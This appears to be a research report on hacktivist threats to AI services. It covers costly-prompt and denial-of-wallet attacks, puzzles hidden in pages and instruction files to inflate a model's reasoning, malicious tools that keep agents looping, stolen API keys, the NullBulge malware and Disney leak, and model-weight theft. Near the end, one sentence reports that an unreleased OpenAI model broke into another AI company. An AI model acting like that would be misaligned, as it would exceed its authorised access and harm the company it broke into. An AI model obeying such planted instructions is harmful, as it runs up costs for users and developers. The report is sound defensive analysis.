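A GPU cluster that can work on N answers at once, each taking T seconds, can serve at most N / T requests per second. With room for 10,000 answers that take ten seconds each, it can serve 1,000 requests a second. If an attacker's requests take 300 seconds each, the maximum falls to 33.3 a second, so about 34 such requests a second would fill the cluster within five minutes. Anonymous Sudan claimed to need about 300 times that rate against a website behind Cloudflare.

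Limiting how often each account can send requests protects a service less than it seems to. Li and colleagues describe ten requests a minute as a typical limit. At that limit, an attacker who needs 34 requests a second to fill the cluster would need 204 accounts, each with about 50 answers in progress. If the provider also allowed each account only five answers at once, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts. Stopping every answer after 30 seconds would have a similar effect, because the attacker would then need 334 requests a second instead of 34.

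Unlike the cluster in the example, real clusters slow down gradually as they fill, and a provider can add machines or serve paying customers first. The largest AI companies also have far more capacity, so an attacker would need more requests and more accounts.

### What a costly prompt does to a bill

In a 2026 version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues put the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models, at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. If a company ran a public question-and-answer page on this model, an ordinary question with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost it 19.5 cents. A hostile question of the same length that triggered 30,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would cost $8.16, about 42 times as much, and a thousand of them would cost $8,160.

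The amplification ratio is the victim's cost divided by the attacker's cost. Anonymous Sudan charged $100 for a day's use of its tool. If an attacker spends that much to send those thousand questions, the ratio is about 82. The ratio depends heavily on the model. Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so the same thousand answers would cost about $1,500 and the ratio would be 15. On GPT-5, at $10 per million, the ratio would be 3.

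The ratio falls sharply if the attacker pays for the tokens. A provider that charges more than its computing costs would make money from such an attack, at least until other customers noticed delays. Denial of wallet therefore works only when someone else pays. The provider pays on a free or flat-rate plan. A developer who builds a public application on somebody else's model pays for every question strangers ask. The owner of a stolen API key pays for whatever the thief does with it.

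Most published experiments report a different ratio, which compares the tokens or time that a hostile request uses with those of an ordinary one. This ratio can be very large, but it does not include the attacker's costs, and it depends heavily on how little the ordinary request used.

### Making a model write too much

Before ChatGPT was released, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, looked for short inputs that would make neural networks use as much time and energy as possible. They started with a pool of random sentences, measured how long the model took to process each one, kept the tenth that took longest, and combined and altered those to make the next pool. An attacker who can time the model's responses can use this method without knowing how the model works internally.

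Energy use and delays often rose by a factor of about 30 on language models. The effect was largest on tasks such as translation and much smaller on two simple classification tasks, where energy use rose by at most 2.2 times. Unfamiliar words contributed to the increase because the software splits them into more tokens. Inputs that produced long translations had a larger effect because the model had to keep running until the translation was complete.

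Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service, which they could access only as paying customers. Inputs of 50 characters raised its response time from about one millisecond to as much as six seconds. Because they sent their roughly 200,000 queries one at a time and at night, to limit the disruption, the test did not show that such inputs would slow the service for other customers.

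An attacker can also tamper with a model's training, including fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own examples. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one poisoned fine-tuning example among nine clean ones, at a cost of less than $1, was enough to affect two proprietary models. One kind of repetitive request then produced answers that ran to the 16,384-token limit, up from an average of about 537 tokens. Poisoned examples in other formats, such as long articles or source code, worked far less well. A hacktivist would first have to get the example into the company's training data, which is much harder than sending a prompt.

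Li and colleagues automated the search for costly prompts on modern chatbots. Their program tries prompts of 20 tokens, measures only the length of each answer and moves towards the kinds of prompt that produced the longest ones. They tested it on eight models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. The search needed only 10,000 tokens to find prompts that filled the cap on four of the models, and up to 100,000 on the others. At mid-2025 prices, a search cost about two cents on DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents on the GPT model.

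These prompts took few resources to find, but one answer of 4,096 tokens does little damage. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it cost about four cents, which the researchers paid themselves. They did not try to overload any commercial service. The prompts also transferred poorly between models. Those made for one Llama model drew answers of fewer than 800 tokens from others in the family, though they worked better on models fine-tuned on the same data. An attacker would probably have to repeat the search for each target, and perhaps after each update.

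Li and colleagues sent ten hostile prompts a minute to their own server, which ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards, and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Each prompt took the server about four minutes to process, so some 40 were soon running at once. After the 80th prompt, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

This server was very weak. It slowed down noticeably even with answers capped at 256 tokens. At ten answers a minute, that is at most 43 tokens a second for the entire machine, a negligible load for a commercial service. The experiment is good evidence that long answers can exhaust a server, but it gives little indication of how many it would take to exhaust OpenAI's.

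*ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes short prompts that make models reason at length, and reports tests on seven open-source and three commercial models. The prompts led to 6.5 to 7 times as much reasoning as ordinary questions. Difficult questions from a mathematics competition already led to 12,338 reasoning tokens on average, and the best of the attack prompts led to only 1.56 times as many. Anyone could therefore get much of the attack's effect by submitting hard maths problems, which a provider cannot refuse to answer.

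Results for the same attack can also differ widely between tests. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on OpenAI's o1, reasoning rose by only about a tenth, but their test used a different model and different questions. The field has no standard way to compare attacks, so *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) proposes common measures, including an "Over-Generation Factor".

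### Hiding work in what the model reads

In the attack that Kumar and colleagues call OverThink, the attacker hides a puzzle in a web page, document or code repository that an AI application is likely to read. When a user asks an innocent question, the application fetches the page, and the model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning before it gives the right answer, so the user sees only a delay. Banning accounts doesn't help, because the costly requests come from honest customers, not the attacker.

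Models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on harder problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small steps gives a model more to check and more chances to go back and start again.

The tests covered nine models and three sets of questions. On o1, the attack increased the number of reasoning tokens 13-fold for questions about current facts and 46-fold for a reading-comprehension set, with no loss of accuracy on either. The increases differ almost entirely because the reading questions needed only 160 reasoning tokens without the attack. Under attack, the totals for the two sets were similar, at about 7,150 and 7,440 tokens.

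An improved version of the attack raised GPT-5's reasoning from 560 to about 15,500 tokens per question, which adds about 15 cents at GPT-5's price. To cost a company $10,000, an attacker would have to get its application to read a poisoned page about 67,000 times. A very popular page might be read that often, but most people who poison a page could not count on it.

Coding agents, which read many files and run for longer, gave mixed results. A poisoned instruction file increased reasoning 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in the open-source program OpenCode. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold, which doesn't match its detailed results. All the finished programs passed their tests, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

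Newer models were no more resistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, produced 3,900, which cost about 20 cents at that model's price. Models that reason more carefully seem more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

### Keeping an agent busy

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, outside programs such as a search engine or a company's customer database. Limiting the length of one answer does not limit the number of steps, so an attacker who can keep the agent running can make a task cost far more than any single answer.

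An agent's cost also grows faster than its number of steps, because many agents resend the whole conversation to the model with each call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this growth. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens, N calls process N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T input tokens. With P = 500 and T = 1,000, ten calls process 50,000 tokens and 20 calls process 200,000, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the input cost.

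Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, assumed that the attacker controls one of the agent's tools. The rewritten tool repeatedly returned messages saying that the agent had made progress and should call again with a long list of values, and it returned the real result only at the end. The largest relative increase in 12 tests was 658-fold, from 87 output tokens to 57,255, although this was the lowest total that the attack produced in any of the tests. The highest was 90,298 tokens, but this was only a 95-fold increase because the ordinary task already used 950.

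Their results on how the attack affects other users are more relevant to disruption. They ran the attack on a server with eight high-end GPUs while it handled ordinary requests, and its output for those requests fell by about half. Before the attack, the server produced at least 2,800 tokens a second, more than 60 times the load that slowed Li and colleagues' machine. The experiment used a simulated agent with 25 queries at a time, so the result may not hold for a large provider that can move work between thousands of machines.

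Zhang and colleagues measured both token use and its cost in dollars. They ran 243 sessions on six families of models. Most sessions used a tool that returned padded results with an instruction to continue. In the most extreme case, the total input was 14,293 times the first call's input. Among the 69 attack sessions for which they had prices, the average cost was 82 cents and the highest was $3.40. Ordinary sessions cost at most 2.5 cents, so the attacks did raise costs, but it would take about 12,000 average attack sessions to cost a victim $10,000.

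A customer can also attack a company that sells an agent for a flat fee. In *OverServe* (2026), Yu, Mamo and colleagues had the customer supply a tool that reports whether a background process has finished, and ask the agent to confirm that it has before stopping. The tool's reports are accurate, but other activity keeps the process from finishing, so the agent keeps checking. In one example, it made 200 calls instead of five and stopped only because it reached the researchers' limit. The largest increase in any test was 94-fold.

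The attacks differ in what the attacker must already have, and this matters more to a hacktivist than the ratios do.

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | Who pays for the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Permission to send text to the model | The attacker, on a service that charges for use |
| *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* | A way to add an example to the training data | Whoever runs the fine-tuned model |
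| Li and colleagues; *ReasoningBomb* | An account, or access to a public chatbot | The provider or developer, unless the attacker pays for each token |
| Kumar and colleagues | A page or file that the application will read | The developer, or the provider on a flat-rate plan |
| Zhou and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Control of a tool that the agent already uses | The agent's owner |
| Yu and colleagues | A customer account and a tool that passes the company's review | The company that sells the agent |

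Control of a tool is a demanding requirement. *From Shield to Target* (2026) calls it a much stronger capability than placing text where an agent will read it. An attacker who controlled a tool that many companies use could probably do worse things than waste their money, such as reading the data they send it.

### Stolen keys

Criminals already run up other people's AI bills on a large scale, without any special prompts. They steal API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer, and resell the access. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, dates the practice to May 2024 and says it has become an industrialised criminal market. Smith, in *AI Token Jacking*, reports that Unit 42, a security team, found that stolen keys reached grey-market resellers within minutes. The resellers' customers send requests through a stolen key, and its owner gets the bill. In one case the charges reached nearly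 $1 million before the victim stopped them.

IBM's *LLMjacking* describes a small startup whose bill rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. Its average daily cost rose roughly 6,800-fold, from about $6 to $41,000. Unlike most of the laboratory ratios, this one compares amounts of money. A bill that large could close a small company, whereas a cost of 82 cents a session would not.

The resellers want cheap access, so the damage to the victim is a side effect. They have some reason to keep spending low enough to go unnoticed, although the reported cases suggest that many don't bother. A hacktivist with a stolen key would have no such reason and could choose the most expensive model and the longest answers.

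### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to cap the length of each answer. On Li and colleagues' small server, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and only a cap of 128, barely enough for a paragraph, kept the service stable. Caps should be more useful on a larger system, because halving the maximum length doubles the number of hostile requests an attacker needs. They still cut off honest users who want a long proof or program.

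Scheduling worked better in a second test, on a server with eight more powerful chips. The researchers let each request produce a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, and then sent it to the back of the queue. The service kept running under ten hostile prompts a minute, but honest users with long tasks faced repeated interruptions and slower answers. Several attackers at once could still make the queue very long, so scheduling works best alongside a quota for each user. A quota that counts tokens or computing time is fairer than one that counts requests, since a reply can be one word or 30,000 tokens long.

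Anomaly detection performed poorly. Li and colleagues tried a program that stops answers with too many repeated phrases. It withstood only a few dozen hostile prompts because the long answers weren't simply repetitive. Checking every answer also slowed the service even before the attack had any effect. The safety monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged less than 3% of the researchers' attacks, because the monitors check for harmful content and an agent that makes too many calls to a legitimate tool produces none.

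Hidden puzzles are easier to remove, but removing them can reduce accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts detected none of their puzzles. Having another model rewrite each page before the main model read it cut reasoning under the simpler version of the attack from six times the normal amount to half the normal amount. Accuracy was 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. Deleting everything that seemed irrelevant to the user's question worked worse, and in one test it left no correct answers. Rewriting also adds the cost of running a second model on every page.

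The most direct protection for agents is a budget. Zhang and colleagues combined limits on prompt size, prompt growth, the number of tool calls and total spending. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped all of them. The growth limit interrupted only two of 1,050 ordinary runs, but the fixed limit on tool calls was far too strict, interrupting all 60 legitimate tasks that needed eight to 12 steps.

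Spending caps had a similar problem. With a cap of ten cents a session, the agent completed 13 of 24 honest tasks, and nine of the 11 failures came after it had reached nine of ten milestones. With a schedule that released up to 16 cents as it made progress, the agent completed 22, though the larger budget may explain the improvement as well as the schedule does. Shortening old tool results before sending them back to the model seems a better tradeoff, since it reduced costs and preserved most of the agent's ability to finish tasks that depended on earlier results.

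A spending cap on a whole account can also let an attacker cause the same outage as a flood of requests. If a developer's application stops when it reaches its daily budget, an attacker who uses up the budget early in the day takes the application offline until the next day. An outage is usually better than an unlimited bill, but a separate limit for each user would avoid both in most cases. Caps also don't always work. IBM reports that some thieves spent past their victims' usage limits.

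Few tools for agents seem to have any of these protections. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects that connect tools to agents and found a working safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. Some of the other 78 may rely on settings outside their code. The maintainers of one widely used toolkit replied that the application using it is responsible for such limits.

### Why hacktivists may prefer a flood

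The known hacktivist attacks on AI providers were ordinary floods of traffic, as far as court records and company statements show. A provider might not recognise or disclose an attack that used prompts to exhaust its service or budget, so the lack of a documented case doesn't prove that nobody has tried. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how common their attack is or discuss why anyone would carry it out. Anonymous Sudan came closest to this kind of attack when it targeted endpoints that needed heavy processing, but it still sent large numbers of requests.

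A flood of traffic suits hacktivists better than prompts that exhaust a service in several ways. They can rent a flood without understanding the target, while an effective prompt may need a separate search for each model. They also don't need an account to flood a login page. Sending prompts from two hundred accounts at an AI company would require email addresses and perhaps payment details, which investigators can trace, as they did with Anonymous Sudan's PayPal accounts. The AI company can also close the two hundred accounts once it notices them.

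Publicity is probably the bigger obstacle. A group that takes ChatGPT offline can post a Check Host link as proof within minutes, but one that adds $8,000 to a developer's bill has nothing to show its followers. Only the developer sees the bill, and has little reason to publish it. Slower answers wouldn't prove an attack either, because AI services often slow down anyway.

Costly prompts would make more sense against a small company whose network provider filters floods well but which pays for an expensive model to answer every question. The attacker could then cause real financial harm from a few hundred addresses. Even so, the reported thefts suggest that a stolen key would be simpler and more damaging than any of the optimised prompts. The attacker would first have to find an exposed key or break into a system that holds one.

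## NullBulge and break-ins made in the name of opposing AI

In 2024, a seller of stolen OpenAI keys who used the name NullBulge claimed to be a group of hacktivists fighting AI and protecting artists. That July, NullBulge published more than a terabyte of Disney's internal messages and files, and said it did so partly because of Disney's approach to AI. In May 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles announced that the group was fake and that Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old from Santa Clarita, California, had agreed to plead guilty.

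### What NullBulge said about itself

The NullBulge persona appeared between April and June 2024, according to SentinelLABS's *NullBulge* (2024), a report by the security company SentinelOne. Its first website went live in late May. NullBulge promised there to hack only people who had committed one of three "sins": promoting cryptocurrency, using AI-generated artwork, or stealing from artists or from platforms that support them (Waite, *Why hackers infiltrated Disney to protest the use of AI-generated art*, 2024). ITPro's *What's really motivating the Disney hackers?* quotes the site's claim that the hacks were meant "to punish those caught stealing".

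Many people shared the complaint about AI art. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker group says it leaked Disney data* (2024) noted that unions of Hollywood actors, writers and crew had all recently fought for limits on AI, a key issue in the 2023 strikes. Anyone who wanted public sympathy for a hack could have found this cause in the news, so the manifesto is weak evidence that its author believed in it.

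### Malware in tools for AI art

ComfyUI is a popular free program that gives the image generator Stable Diffusion a graphical interface. Users can add functions by installing extensions. One extension, ComfyUI_LLMVISION, let them use GPT-4 and Claude 3 in the same interface but also stole their passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*.

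The attacker hid the malicious code in software that the extension installed. Python programs usually come with a list of the libraries they need, and an installer fetches them. vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) found that this extension's list pointed to fake copies of the libraries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for programmers. The attacker did not need to break into either company to do this. The fake libraries collected browser passwords, card details and browsing history, and sent them to a Discord server that the attacker controlled. They could also download more malware, take screenshots and steal cryptocurrency wallets. Someone who read only the extension's main code could have missed the malicious code.

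Users of hobbyist AI tools were easy to attack because a ComfyUI extension has all the permissions of the person who installs it. It can open any file that person can, whereas a web browser normally keeps a site's code away from the rest of the computer. Hobbyists also often install tools by strangers, because new models come out constantly and volunteers write much of the software for them. Many do this without a company security team monitoring them, on home computers where they are also signed in to their email, their bank and perhaps their employer's systems.

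A tool that works also raises little suspicion. The Reddit user who exposed the extension had installed it too, and reported a wave of login attempts on their personal accounts soon afterwards.

NullBulge used similar traps elsewhere. SentinelLABS found two more infected AI tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, and infected mods (player-made additions) for the driving game BeamNG. The mods installed programs that let the attacker control the computer remotely, which then delivered ransomware, which encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. NullBulge built its ransomware with a leaked kit for LockBit, a well-known strain. SentinelLABS described NullBulge as a "low-sophistication actor" that relied on widely available malware.

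By 9 June 2024 the extension's GitHub page carried a notice that the "NULLBULGE GROUP" had compromised it and that the developer should "think twice about releasing ai tools on such a weakly secured account". NullBulge claimed to have hijacked the accounts of an innocent developer called AppleBotzz. SentinelLABS doubted this because the page had never offered a harmless version of the extension. It thought NullBulge probably ran the AppleBotzz accounts itself, but did not have enough evidence to confirm this.

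### From a home computer to Disney's Slack

The best account of the Disney break-in comes from Kramer's plea agreement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles summarised in *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer* (2025). Kramer admitted that in early 2024 he posted a supposed AI art program on GitHub and other sites. It contained a malicious file that gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it. A Disney employee downloaded the program onto a personal computer in April or May.

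The Wall Street Journal's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (2025) identified the employee as Matthew Van Andel, who had been trying out AI software at home. The program helped create images, so he had no obvious reason to distrust it. The newspaper dated the download to February, but the plea agreement's date is probably more reliable because Kramer and the prosecutors both accepted it.

404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies the program Van Andel installed as the ComfyUI extension, but prosecutors did not name it in their announcement. If the February date is right, the program was probably something else, because the extension supported Claude 3, which came out in March. Kramer may have posted several infected programs.

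Kramer used Van Andel's computer to reach an online account that stored passwords for personal and work services. The Wall Street Journal reports that this was 1Password, a password manager, and that the hacker also obtained session cookies, small files that a website saves on a computer after someone logs in. A thief who copies them can often enter the same account without a password. Kramer then entered Disney's Slack, the service its employees used for internal messages.

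Van Andel had protected many of his accounts with a second login code, but 1Password generated those codes too. 1Password itself required only a username and password. A second check there would have made the theft harder but might not have prevented it. A 1Password spokesman told the newspaper that an attacker who can record what someone types has "nearly unrestricted access". Van Andel's antivirus software had found nothing, but a second program found the malware almost immediately.

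Google's Mandiant group found that intruders used stolen credentials in nearly 40% of financially motivated break-ins in 2024, about twice the share in 2022.

In May 2024 Kramer downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Slack channels. News reports at the time said 1.2 terabytes, but the two figures may describe the same data, because NullBulge announced "1.1TiB" and a tebibyte (TiB) is about 10% larger than a terabyte. The leak contained more than 44 million messages. That averages about 25 kilobytes per message, far more than text alone would take up, so most of the data must have been attached files. The leak included computer code, customers' private information, employees' passport numbers, and revenue figures for theme parks and streaming.

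### The threats and the leak

In June, NullBulge began to hint publicly at what it had. Maruf's *Hacker group claims it leaked internal Disney Slack messages over AI concerns* mentions a post that appeared to show visitor, booking and revenue data from Disneyland Paris. At the end of the month, the group also announced a leak of artwork from the animated series *DuckTales*.

On 11 July Van Andel received a message on Discord from a stranger who knew about a lunch with colleagues that he had discussed on Slack. He called Disney's security team, which confirmed that someone had broken into his Slack account. During the call, the hacker emailed him: "Respond, do what we want, or end up on the net."

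Kramer published the Slack files the next day, along with Van Andel's bank, medical and personal information. According to The Wall Street Journal, the leak included every login stored in Van Andel's 1Password account. People hijacked his children's Roblox accounts and posted offensive messages from his social media accounts. A countdown to the release was already running on NullBulge's profiles on 11 July, so Kramer had probably decided to publish before he knew whether Van Andel would reply.

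NullBulge also suggested that Van Andel had helped it. It wrote on a forum that "our insider man got cold feet and kicked us out", according to TheWrap's *Disney Investigating Hack by Anti-AI Group*. It told CNN that he knew the hackers had access, and that he had removed them once and then let them "walk right back in". NullBulge had named a Disney software manager on its website, and Waite wrote that week that it was unclear whether he had knowingly taken part. The prosecutors' account includes no insider and treats Van Andel as a victim.

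Disney fired Van Andel 11 days after the first message. The company said an examination of his work computer showed he had accessed pornography, which he denies. He lost his health insurance and about $200,000 in bonuses, and in December his lawyer demanded an eight-figure settlement from Disney.

### The guilty plea and sentence

Prosecutors charged Kramer on 1 May 2025 with accessing a computer to obtain information and with threatening to damage a protected computer. He pleaded guilty to both charges, which each carried up to five years in prison. He also admitted breaking into the computers and accounts of at least two other people who had downloaded his program. His plea is stronger evidence than the untested charges against the Omer brothers because he accepted these facts himself.

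MyNewsLA reports that Kramer was sentenced to one year and three months in prison, an eighth of the maximum. Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) gives the sentencing date as 15 May 2026 and reports that officials did not immediately say whether he would have to compensate his victims.

Security researchers had concluded months before the charges that NullBulge was probably one American. The claim to be Russian still misled some people, and WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry lists Russia as the group's country of origin. Kramer used the persona to pass as a foreign group, not to hide a government's role. A company that believed him might have wasted time looking for a team abroad.

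Kramer's plea, as prosecutors announced it, does not cover NullBulge's ransomware, game mods or sales of stolen data. He is probably responsible for these too, because SentinelLABS attributes them to the same operation based on shared names, accounts and malware.

### Whether NullBulge was hacktivism

NullBulge fits a loose definition of hacktivism because it said it was attacking for a cause. It is less clear whether Kramer believed in that cause, or whether it affected what he did.

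SentinelLABS found that NullBulge had sold stolen login data on a criminal forum and OpenAI keys through an online shop, and it concluded that the operation's activities were "financially focused". These sales are strong evidence against NullBulge's stated motive of opposing AI. Selling the OpenAI keys contradicts that motive more directly, since someone who wants people to use less AI has little reason to sell them access to OpenAI's models.

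NullBulge's victims did not always fit its own rules. Some had downloaded a mod for a driving game, which is not one of the group's three "sins". An artist who tried an AI tool out of curiosity would also have lost their passwords, even if they never published an image.

Disney fitted the cause better, and NullBulge told CNN that it had chosen the company because of its artist contracts, its approach to AI and its "blatant disregard for the consumer". Waite adds that Disney had set up a task force in 2023 to find ways to cut costs with AI. But Vigliarolo, writing in The Register after the plea agreement, observed that Kramer did not seem to have been targeting Disney. He had offered his program to anyone, and a Disney employee happened to download it. The published reasons for choosing Disney came about two months after he took the data.

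Kramer's choice of AI tools as bait does not by itself show sincere opposition to AI, because ordinary thieves use the same bait. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* describes attackers who paid to put a malicious link at the top of Google's results for Claude plugins, apparently to steal login credentials. Many people look for AI tools and are willing to install unfamiliar ones, which is enough to explain why a thief would use them as bait.

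There is also some evidence that Kramer was sincere. He gave Disney's data away when he could have tried to sell it or demand a ransom. NullBulge told CNN that it had made no demands because Disney would have responded by locking its systems and coming after the hackers. Most of NullBulge's website was about its cause and its rules, and Kramer kept explaining the cause to reporters, which earned him no money directly.

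That explanation leaves out the threats to Van Andel. The US law against threatening to damage a protected computer applies to people who intend to extort money or something else of value, so Kramer's plea suggests that he wanted something from his victim. Prosecutors did not specify what it was in their announcement. He may have wanted money or more access to Disney. Publicity could also have helped a seller of stolen data, as the attack on ChatGPT advertised Anonymous Sudan's service.

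Kramer may have been mainly a thief, even if he did dislike AI art. Opposition to AI art seems to have influenced how he presented his attacks, and perhaps his decision to publish Disney's files, but it explains little about how he found his victims or what he did with most of their data. Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company ImmuniWeb, was already sceptical of the group's stated motives in 2024, according to ITPro.

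The leak did bring the cause publicity. News reports repeated NullBulge's complaints alongside those of Hollywood's unions, which had spent months negotiating over the same issue. But the files that reporters described, including advertising plans, discussions of job candidates and photos of employees' dogs, had little to do with AI art.

Disney told investors in August 2024 that it did not expect the breach to have a material effect on its business. The next month it announced that most of the company would stop using Slack by the end of the year (Lake, 2024, *Disney says most of its business will stop using Slack*), which would change its messaging software but not its use of AI.

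### Other claimed victims and a threat to artists

NullBulge claimed other victims, including an American non-profit, a company involved in AI and cryptocurrency, and a streamer in India, according to WatchGuard. Only the AI and cryptocurrency company clearly matches NullBulge's stated cause. The claims are weak evidence of further politically motivated break-ins because NullBulge had already lied about its location, its size and its supposed insider.

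An attack can also involve artists and AI without opposing AI. 404 Media's *Hackers Threaten to Submit Artists' Data to AI Models* describes how a ransomware group called LunaLock attacked Artists&Clients, a website where people commission independent artists. LunaLock said it had stolen and encrypted the site's data. It threatened to publish the data and send all the artwork to AI companies for training unless it was paid a ransom.

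LunaLock's threat depended on a fear that NullBulge also claimed to have, that AI companies would use artists' work without permission. LunaLock put pressure on the website and told users to urge its owners to pay. Although the message was about protecting art from AI, the attackers wanted money and the artists were the victims.

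## Whether hacktivists could steal data or model weights

Ryan Kramer, the man behind NullBulge, used widely available malware and one employee's passwords to copy about 1.1 terabytes of Disney's data from Slack, which sends messages and files to anyone with a valid login. The weights of a very large AI model might take up roughly the same amount of storage, but they would be much harder to copy. An AI company's customers never need a copy of the weights, so the company can keep them on machines that only a few employees can reach.

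### Attacker tiers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual starting point for thinking about model theft. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attackers into five capability tiers by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
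|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state agencies, in ordinary operations |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in top-priority operations |

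Each tier has a matching security level. For example, a company at Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop most attackers in tier 3, but probably not an intelligence agency that is specifically targeting it.

Hacktivists have no tier of their own, because the tiers measure resources and hacktivism is a motive. Kramer seems to belong in tier 1 or 2. Anonymous Sudan had about five members and more than a year to work, but their experience was in DDoS attacks, so they would probably rank no higher than tier 2 for a break-in. Handala could rank in tier 4 if Iran's intelligence ministry runs it, as the United States says. A security team therefore can't tell much about which security level it needs just from knowing that an attacker is a hacktivist.

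RAND also listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and asked experts how feasible each was for each tier. Only eight were infeasible for the bottom three tiers but feasible for the top two. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the experts were rating attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security, and the tier 3 scores describe the most capable attacker in that tier. Many of the methods also would not yield the weights on their own.

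### What AI companies promise

Anthropic has been the most explicit about hacktivists. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed them first among the attackers it aimed to stop from stealing model weights, before criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. The company promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but excluded governments that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, so the promise does not cover an employee with such access who shares the hacktivists' politics.

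Anthropic wrote in its policy's change log that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. This reasoning applies better to a spy, who would keep a stolen model secret, than to a hacktivist, who would probably publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unguarded model at once.

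Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer lists attackers by type. The company promises to maintain or improve its 2025 protections, which presumably still cover hacktivists. It also recommends that every leading developer guard against "opportunistic theft" of weights and reach roughly RAND's SL4 once models become more dangerous, but says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that hacking is not one of the policy's four threat models, although hacking influenced much of the company's latest risk report, including the appendix on weight security.

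OpenAI makes no promise specific to hacktivists. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company to protecting its more dangerous models from "external and internal adversaries". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, adds that the company encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and restricts outbound traffic by default where models run. OpenAI does not match these measures to a RAND level, so outsiders can't tell which tier of attacker they should stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, partly because one of its unreleased models had broken into another AI company.

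Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the framework sets a new standard, Security Level 2+, for models that people could misuse. The standard is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It should stop a lone professional hacker and perhaps some tier 3 groups, so it covers most hacktivists who work without a government's help.

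### The stages of a theft

An attacker needs only a chatbot's public address to flood it, but stealing data or model weights requires access inside the company, such as a working login or control of an employee's laptop. Attackers can get that access through malware, a stolen password or a careless supplier. Kramer needed little more than this at Disney, because the account he took over already had access to thousands of Slack channels.

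An ordinary employee's account should not be able to reach the machines that hold the weights, so the thief must next gain wider permissions. Anthropic makes this harder by requiring a physical security key, a written reason and a second person's approval each time an employee wants to access the weights, and the approval is temporary. A thief with one employee's password would still lack the key and would have to deceive a colleague into approving the request.

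Then the thief has to find the weights in an unfamiliar network without attracting attention. Anthropic (2026) included fake model weights in its plans for these protections, which would alert the security team if somebody opened them. Finally, the thief has to move a very large file out of the network before anyone notices and cuts the connection.

An attacker has to pass every stage, so any one attacker is unlikely to succeed. With a 50% chance at each of the four stages, an attacker would succeed about once in 16 attempts. But if 20 groups with those odds tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 72%. These odds are invented, and real ones against a leading AI company should be much lower, but the chance of at least one success would still grow with the number of attempts. RAND warned that its scores describe a single operation and that many attempts raise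 the overall risk.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Copying a model takes 8Pb / r seconds, where P is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), b is the number of bytes used to store each one, and r is the connection's speed in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
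|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

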